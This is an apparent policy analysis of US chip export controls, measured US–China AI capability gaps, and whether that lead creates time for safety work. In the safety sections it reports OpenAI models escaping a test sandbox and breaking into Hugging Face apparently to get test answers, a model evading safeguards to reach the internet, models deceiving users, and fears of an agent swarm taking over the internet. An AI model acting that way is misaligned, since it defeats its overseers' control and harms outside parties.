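Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that supplied computing power to Chinese customers, is the best known of the seven companies the department listed on 23 November. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any occurred. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean investigations were still going on. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba.

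American investigators had opened their case on Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia had put the company on its own no-sell list in June 2025. A listing two years into an investigation gives everyone involved plenty of time to set up another company.

Washington also kept the affiliates rule suspended, which would extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule was due to come back into force on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it to 10 January 2027.

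### What the leaks do to the earlier evidence

If Chinese laboratories did much of their work on smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, we can infer little from their success about how they would do without those chips. This weakens the argument, which critics often make, that the controls failed because a Chinese model came close to an American one.

Washington only partly enforced the controls over the past four years, and that policy produced both the delay they imposed on China and the acceleration they provoked. A laboratory that could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia had less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, so strict enforcement might provoke a bigger response than any seen so far.

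The leaks probably reduced the delay more than the acceleration, though. A rule can alarm Beijing as soon as Washington announces it, but it delays a laboratory only if the laboratory runs short of chips. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment also depended little on whether ByteDance could rent chips abroad, because Huawei needed that equipment to make its processors and data centres in Malaysia could not replace it.

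This offers supporters of the controls only limited reassurance. Defenders of any failed policy can say it would have worked if it had been enforced, and the renting wasn't an enforcement failure, since the government had left it legal for years. If Washington can't keep chips from leaking for more than a few months at a time, the policy should be judged by how it performs with those leaks.

### Early reactions

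Chinese companies treated the rule as a serious setback. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that it "sets everyone back in China" and that a future version of Tencent's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

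Suppliers reacted before anyone had refused a licence. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. An analyst at Maybank expects new model releases in China to slow significantly. He thinks start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax will suffer most, because they may have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

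The chairman of the House committee on China said the rule would help "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Some in Congress want to go further. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes a bill on remote access that has passed the House, and Senate proposals that include letting Congress review chip licences.

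AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that several experts expect China to respond by building more of its own chips, and that a shortage is expected in the short term. The experts may well be right about China's response, but events in the first few weeks could not confirm it, because new chip factories take years to build.

There are few forecasts of how the rule will affect the gap between models. Michael Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, expects the American lead to grow to nine months, up from three to six. He gives the figure in the caption of an illustration and doesn't explain how he reached it, so it is best read as a guess by someone who follows the industry.

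### Two policies and their effects to 2030

The most useful forecast so far is of computing power rather than of the lead in months. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, which researches China, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It considers two policies.

Under firm enforcement, Washington closes off remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200. Under managed sales, it also shuts the unregulated channels, but lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the big American cloud companies. Rhodium Group projects both policies to 2030, with Chinese chip production growing either slowly or quickly. The figures show how many times as much computing power the United States would have as China.

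| | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese chipmaking | 2030, fast Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm enforcement** | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| **Managed sales** | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Firm enforcement raises the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. It also produces a larger advantage in 2030, whether Chinese chipmaking grows quickly or slowly. But this comparison assumes that American policy doesn't affect how fast China builds chips, which the critics dispute.

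If the critics are right that enforcement causes the fast growth and managed sales prevent it, the fair comparison for 2030 is between enforcement with fast growth and sales with slow growth. Both give an advantage of 5. Even on the assumption most favourable to the critics, the two policies tie in 2030, and enforcement is well ahead in 2027.

The reason is easier to see with quantities than with ratios, so we set American computing power in 2030 at 100 and assume it is the same under both policies.

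| China's computing power in 2030 (United States = 100) | Slow chipmaking | Fast chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm enforcement** | 6 | 20 |
| **Managed sales** | 20 | 33 |

Fast rather than slow growth in chipmaking would give China about 14 more units of computing power by 2030, roughly what it would get from access to American computing power. Enforcement would therefore do no better than managed sales in 2030 only if it caused China's chipmaking to grow fast instead of slowly. If it caused half of that increase, China would have 13 units and the American advantage would be nearly 8, compared with 5 under managed sales. Enforcement would leave the United States worse off in 2030 only if it pushed Chinese chipmaking beyond Rhodium Group's optimistic case or failed to block China's access to American chips.

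### How enforcement could still backfire

The second possibility is more worrying. Suppose Washington announces firm enforcement, Beijing responds with the full push for fast growth, and half of the American computing power leaks through anyway. China then has 20 units from the fast case plus 7 from the leaks, and the American advantage falls to 3.7, which is worse than under managed sales with slow growth. Gregory Allen made a similar argument about the partial controls of 2018 to 2020.

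Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, on the day the department issued the rule. The postponed affiliates rule and the case-by-case licences also support Rhodium's forecast.

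Whether a muddle backfires depends on how much of China's chipmaking effort American policy still controls, which is probably not much. Beijing kept pressing companies to buy Chinese chips while Washington was offering them H200s, so managed sales seem unlikely to hold Chinese chipmaking to the slow path. Enforcement can't easily produce the fast path by creating more demand either, because SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity in November 2026 and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year. If frightened, Beijing could spend more on the bottlenecks in memory and lithography, but it was already spending heavily.

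If policy has little influence on Chinese chipmaking, the right comparison is within each column of the table. Enforcement then leads by 17 to 5 in one column and 5 to 3 in the other, though the 5 to 3 lead is small enough that other errors could outweigh it.

One such error could come from Rhodium Group's measure, which compares the chips located in the United States with the chips that Chinese firms can use. The American total leaves out American companies' data centres abroad, and any chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia would count on both sides of the ratio. The two policies may also leave the United States with different amounts of computing power. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, chips that China doesn't get will mostly go to American companies and their allies, which favours enforcement. If supply later exceeds demand, losing Chinese rent would instead hurt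 American cloud companies.

The larger uncertainty is how many months of lead extra computing power produces. A sixfold advantage is about two and a half doublings, and on Parekh's figures it has coincided with a lead of three to six months. By that crude measure, each doubling has added one to two and a half months, so going from a sixfold to a twelvefold advantage would add about the same, which is less than Parekh expects. It could add more if a shortage of chips also keeps Chinese laboratories from running the experiments that lead to better methods, or if the crackdown on distillation removes another way of catching up.

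### After 2030

Rhodium Group's scenarios end in 2030, when the critics' case begins to look stronger. Where the two policies tie, China has 20 units under either one. It makes nearly all of those chips itself under enforcement, but only 6 units under managed sales, where the other 14 are American.

Suppose that after 2030 China's own supply grows 25% a year relative to America's, while the American chips it uses only keep pace with American computing power. These growth rates are invented. By 2032 China would have 31 units under enforcement and 23 under managed sales, so the United States would have about 3.2 times as much computing power as China under enforcement and 4.3 times as much under managed sales. Under managed sales, Washington could also cut off the rented chips, leaving China with 9 units and the United States with 11 times as much. Jensen Huang and others hope to gain this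 leverage by keeping China dependent, and renting chips provides more of it than selling them, because nobody can take back chips that have been sold.

The leverage exists only if Beijing lets its companies become that dependent, and its treatment of the H200 suggests it won't. Using the leverage would also set off the push for self-reliance that the sales were meant to avoid. Still, someone who expects the important years to come in the 2030s and thinks American policy largely determines how fast China builds chips has a coherent reason to prefer managed sales.

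Someone who expects AI to start building its successors without human help before then should care much more about the figures of 12 and 7 for 2027. Rhodium Group treats this as the central disagreement. Supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, expect such a system to give whoever builds it first a decisive lead, while Huang expects it to be another step in ordinary progress. Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development is another reason to value the near-term advantage, because he thinks the United States can slow down only if China does too.

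## Whether the gap widened or narrowed, 2023 to 2026

Chips, researchers and rented data centres affect the lead only through the models they help laboratories build. Several organisations have compared American and Chinese models directly, and their estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from under two months to about eight months. Some of that range comes from differences among Chinese models, but more comes from the choice of tests and the definition of catching up.

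### The main measurements

Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates of the gap. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by fitting them to all the known results. The scale is set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI calculates how long ago the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

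The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then looked for the American model with the closest overall ability (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did much the same with a newer Chinese model. Two other studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, but only on hacking and related skills. One is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other is an October study summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

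Stanford University's 2026 AI Index uses ratings from users who pick the better of two answers to the same question. Each model's rating depends on which models it beats. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the figures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, gives the most recent estimate, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

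| Who measured | What they compared | Period | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | User preferences | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
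| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 3 months |

CAISI's two results don't establish that China gained two months between April and July. The July assessment left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had scored 46% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 79%, so the change of tests may explain part of the difference. The evidence of narrowing is somewhat better in hacking, because AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI's newer figure comes mainly from narrow tasks, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the gap was a bit longer on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps.

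*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a July test in which Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models but ranked above GLM-5.2. It does not estimate the gap in months, and its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

### How eight points became four months

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing one by the other gives:

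**8 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.57 years, or about 7 months**

Yet Epoch AI reports a gap of four months. Most of the difference comes from its generous definition of catching up. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculates every model's score many times from random samples. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed model if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored about two points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. K2.6 was probably the weaker model, but a shortfall that small may count as a match under the 5% rule.

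If the open model must actually score higher, the average gap rises to six months. The remaining difference of one month is within the margin of error, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, and 7 points at 14 points a year is six months. Dividing the gap by the yearly gain also assumes steady progress, but the top score stays flat for weeks and then jumps when a company releases a new model.

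Six months is therefore the better estimate of how far behind the open models were. The four-month figure measures roughly how long the closed models' lead had been larger than chance could easily explain.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, whereas CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that are not public. On one of the non-public benchmarks, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both models scored at least 96% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, leaving little room for any gap to show.

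V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hard hacking challenges, scoring 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%, so a test's difficulty may matter as much as whether it is private. Across 17 benchmarks, however, *How far behind are open models?* finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests, which would make its own estimates of the lag too low.

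CAISI's eight-month gap also applies to only one company. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5, which agrees with CAISI's result, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher. By that index, the best Chinese model in April was about five months behind.

**User preferences.** Stanford's 2.7% gap is hard to interpret because the zero on this kind of rating scale is arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026, about 40 more than Dola-Seed-2.0, the best Chinese model. On the usual version of the scale, that means users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave that prediction unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6%. Stanford's figures show the lead growing since February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, or about 6 points.

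Voters judge what they can see, so voting suits attractive web pages better than difficult proofs. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied largely on rankings based on such votes. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages in tests by Arena, a company that collects these votes.

**The mix of tasks.** In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) found K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and K3 was good at both. It was much weaker at research-level mathematics, where it scored below an OpenAI model from seven months earlier. The blogger regards the Artificial Analysis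 index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. Epoch AI's broader mix is probably a better guide to the danger a model poses or its value in research.

**Open or Chinese models.** Open models and Chinese models were quite different groups in 2024, when the best open model was sometimes American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 129 that July, while the best Chinese model scored 125. This helps explain why Epoch AI found open models only three months behind on average between 2023 and October 2025, when its average for Chinese models was seven months. By 2026 nearly all the best open models were Chinese, but Alibaba kept the weights of some of its strongest models private, so measuring only open models could slightly understate how capable China's best models were.

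Measured in time, the gap is smallest on the day a Chinese laboratory releases a record-breaking model, and it grows by a day every day until the next one. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model, which fits Raschka's figure of three months. If those 93 days ended with its release on 23 October, the gap had grown to about four and a half months by 3 December. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at release. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index.

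**Unreleased models.** Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch AI's index at 161, which no publicly available model reached until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. The best American model may therefore have been about two months ahead of the best one available to the public. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, but outsiders don't know how good they are. If Chinese laboratories release models sooner after finishing them than American laboratories do, comparisons of public models understate the American lead.

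Allowing for all this, the American lead was most likely about five to seven months across a broad range of abilities for most of 2026. It was shorter in coding and everyday use, and probably longer on difficult problems that developers hadn't seen.

### Did the lead fall from over a year to two or three months?

Graylin argues that American controls have failed to preserve the lead. He writes that it was once 12 to 14 months and shrank to two or three while Washington kept tightening the controls, but he doesn't explain where either figure comes from.

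The higher figure matches Epoch AI's maximum gap of 14 months, in May 2024. DeepSeek's V2 came out that month with a score of 124.6, and the first American model to beat that score was GPT-4, from March 2023. But American models had hardly improved in the meantime. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the best American model in early May 2024 scored 127.6, three points more than V2.

In June 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which scored 125.3. That is within a point of GPT-4, so Epoch AI's rule treats the two as equal, and the gap fell in one month from 14 months to about three. China's best score had risen by less than a point, but this was enough to cut the gap by 11 months because American scores had risen very little over a year. The margins of error on these early scores are several points wide, so the 14-month gap is a poor baseline.

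Graylin's lower figure of two months is too low for the spring of 2026, when he was writing. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four to six months behind, and CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind. The benchmarks that DeepSeek itself chose suggested a gap of two months.

The timing doesn't fit his argument well either. On Epoch AI's current scores, China came closest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 five weeks after o1, the first American model to outscore it. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around then. The American lead shrank in 2024, after the first two rounds of chip controls, but it was larger again in 2026.

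### The gap beside the dates of the controls

Anyone hoping to use a lead needs to know how long it lasts, meaning how many months pass before a Chinese model beats a given American one. The table shows this using Epoch AI's exact scores, without the one-point tolerance, which is why GPT-4's lead appears to have lasted 18 months.

| American model | First Chinese model to beat it | Months later | American chip policy in between |
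|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18 | Tighter limits on chips, October 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6 | Controls on memory and equipment, December 2024 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | The same |
| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 7 | H20 ban, April to July 2025 |
| o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 | H20 ban; H200 sales approved, December 2025 |
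| GPT-5, August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 | H200 sales approved, but no deliveries |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 | The same |

SemiAnalysis used a simple average of four benchmarks and got a similar result for 2024, with DeepSeek's V3 roughly matching GPT-4o after seven months.

Since mid-2024 Chinese laboratories have taken between four and nine months to beat each of these models. The wait did not get steadily shorter or longer as the controls tightened. It should have got shorter if the controls had sped up Chinese laboratories more than they slowed them down. The longest wait since GPT-4 overlaps with the H20 ban, but one case out of seven is weak evidence, and the H20 was mainly a chip for running models rather than training them.

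Epoch AI's scores also give a rough estimate of each country's rate of progress. The best Chinese score rose by about 14 points a year between November 2023 and September 2024, and by about 15 a year from then until July 2026. The American pace rose much more, from 6 points a year to 14, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. So China was catching up quickly until the United States sped up to roughly the same pace. The scores show no clear Chinese acceleration after the controls, though the early ones are too uncertain to rule out a modest increase.

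A steady gap is compatible with several accounts of what the controls did:

- They made no difference. Chinese laboratories stay a few months behind because that is how long it takes to learn what the leaders have done and repeat it.
- They imposed a large delay and provoked an equally large acceleration. In the sum *d* − *a*, 8 − 8 leaves the gap exactly where 0 − 0 does.
- They stopped China from catching up completely. China had been gaining quickly until late 2024, with more researchers every year and American models to learn from, and might have drawn level if it had had more chips.

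We can't tell from the gap alone which of these explanations is right. The evidence on chips counts against the first, because Chinese laboratories had far less computing power and complained about it. The second requires an acceleration large enough to make up for the missing chips, and neither Huawei's output nor DeepSeek's methods had come close to doing that by 2026. The third is therefore the most plausible, though distillation and smuggled or rented chips probably did more to keep the gap from growing than the effort that the restrictions provoked.

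The dates in the table are also only a rough guide, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips from before the October 2023 rule, and Chinese laboratories could still rent restricted chips for most of 2026.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips should be easier to judge. Its grace period ends in February 2027, so any effect should start to appear in models released later that year. If Chinese laboratories then take a year or more to beat each new American model, the rule will be a likely cause. The evidence would be stronger if start-ups that rent chips fell behind while large companies that own theirs kept up, because a general slowdown in Chinese AI would affect both.

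### Why a month of lead is worth more than it was

A month's lead is a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. At the American pace before September 2024, a seven-month lead equaled 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. At the later pace, it equals about 8. On any one benchmark, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, whatever the model's index score, so a seven-month lead is now more than twice as large a difference in ability as it was before.

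The gap in months and the gap in points can move in opposite directions. In May 2024 the best Chinese model was 14 months and 3 points behind. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was 5 months and 8 points behind. Neither measure alone is a safe basis for concluding that China was catching up or falling behind, because the gap in points swings widely with each release. It was almost 10 points when DeepSeek released V3, fell to 3 when it released R1 a few weeks later, and was about 5 when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

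GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4 Pro, and on CAISI's scale its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times out of ten.

The length of the tasks that models can do gives a similar picture. Scaling01 cites a trend in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long. If the doubling took a year, the same lead would mean tasks only 1.4 times as long.

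Months are still the right unit for the safety margin, because they measure how long a leader could pause before its rival drew level. By that measure, the United States had less room in 2026 than the two-year lead in Amodei's example would have given it. But models also improve more in each of those months. In the half year a laboratory might need to understand a new model, the best American score now rises by about 7 points, compared with 3 at the earlier pace.

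## Whether the lead produced time for safety

An American lead of about half a year gives extra time for safety only if an American laboratory decides to wait. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both waited, but only for weeks. By then the American and Chinese governments were discussing the dangers of AI while adding new restrictions on each other's technology.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

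In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argues for using the lead. He saw little sense in the pause people proposed in 2023 because he didn't know what researchers would do with the time. The models of that year could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models can now act on their own and deceive people, and he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

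Amodei wanted that time soon, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because of an incident in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, apparently to find the answers to the test. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet if it were as badly aligned as those models.

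His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
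3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits how far the second step can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Any longer slowdown would need China's agreement. For this reason, Amodei's essay on slowing down also asks Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026).

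Amodei is more relaxed about China in his second essay, from 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. In the essay, Amodei still backs three bills on export controls. He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which is close to what critics say about countries.

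### Is the lead big enough, and is it safe to widen it?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. Amodei's example is China using AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that a better model isn't enough to build drones, which also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. He wants to know which capability China would lead in, by how much, and whether the other side could counter it.

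Those are good questions, but the example partly weakens his argument. China already has an enormous manufacturing industry, so software may be the part it lacks. Amodei is easier to challenge where he writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". By October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved in ways that might affect them.

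Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to general AI. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about superintelligence. Beijing's known responses so far have been export licences, import limits and threats of countermeasures, all far short of an attack. But a lead of half a year is a weak test of a theory about very large leads, and Amodei wants a larger lead.

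Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the lead is much too short to be the main source of safety. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that this requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing while trying to slow China down.

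Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic because it measures the lead in computing power. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one overall and 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this second advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, since extra chips bring diminishing returns. That is roughly a square-root relationship:

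**√3.5 ≈ 1.9**

If the American laboratory moved half of its research computing to safety work, it would still have 1.75 times its rival's research computing. Since √1.75 is about 1.3, it would do research about 30% faster. On these figures, the United States could devote much of its research computing to safety without ever falling behind.

This is the best argument I know of that chip controls create a safety margin, because it doesn't depend on anyone pausing development to use up a lead of a few months. It requires the computing advantage to last, and Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed or China pooled its chips in one project. He points out that the lead would help little if China could steal a finished model. American laboratories are not on course to protect their models against a determined government, so he would use some of the time gained to improve security.

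### How much time the companies took

OpenAI's delays followed safety failures in its models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI held up training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, because it fell short in alignment tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI gave up several weeks of sales in a close commercial race, but even a company with no Chinese competitors would have had good reason not to release a model that deceived its users.

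Anthropic's delay is a better example of a company choosing to give up part of its lead. It postponed pretraining its next model, the main stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

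A six-week delay is about a quarter of a six-month lead. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so dangerous abilities may arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Lifland's model gives a median delay in their arrival of only two or three days, less than 2% of the lead, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. He estimates that if the company kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates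 come from a speculative model, but they suggest that rules on how companies use their AI models matter more than a late start to one training run.

Outsiders can't easily verify the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. The evaluators now working inside the company could answer that question if they were free to publish what they saw.

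Another commenter guessed that Anthropic felt able to wait because defences against distillation had made Chinese laboratories fall behind. If so, a restriction on China directly produced time for safety. But Amodei's own comparison suggests a different constraint. American companies are only a few months apart, so one that waits alone will probably be overtaken by another American company well before a Chinese one catches up. A wider lead over China doesn't solve that problem, which is why his second step needs the American companies to act together.

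### China as a reason not to wait

American officials and companies have often cited China when arguing against delay. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States could pause, because China might not, and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield AI companies from a patchwork of state laws. It argued that such laws could weaken America's position, and that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking.

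People still made the argument after the incidents of 2026. In the week of Amodei's first essay, President Trump wrote a series of posts about winning the AI race. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called keeping the lead over China critical. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thinks the September debate was as much about competition with China and deadlock in Washington as about safety.

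It is harder to show that fear of China changed any decision. A company that expects a law to cost it money will oppose the law with or without competition from China, but China is a more attractive reason to give in public. Citing China also doesn't always work. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, although the ban's supporters had said that state rules would help China.

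If the lead itself created room for safety, officials should worry less about delay as it grows. The lead was longer in 2026 than when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the White House had become more interested in safety. Its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But OpenAI's runaway agents are a much more obvious cause of that interest than a few extra months of lead. Officials also cite China as a reason not to delay both when the lead is narrow, because America might lose it, and when it is wide, because America must keep it. A longer lead may therefore not end this argument as Amodei hopes.

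### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments began official talks on AI after the chip controls. In November 2023, a month after Washington tightened its limits on chips, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks. Officials met in Geneva the following May, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a real but modest result, and the Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office.

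Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Around Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised it. They met in Shenzhen in November, three days after Washington issued its rule on renting chips abroad. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said the day after the meeting that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI, and that Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China gave a shorter account, promising more cooperation on AI with little detail.

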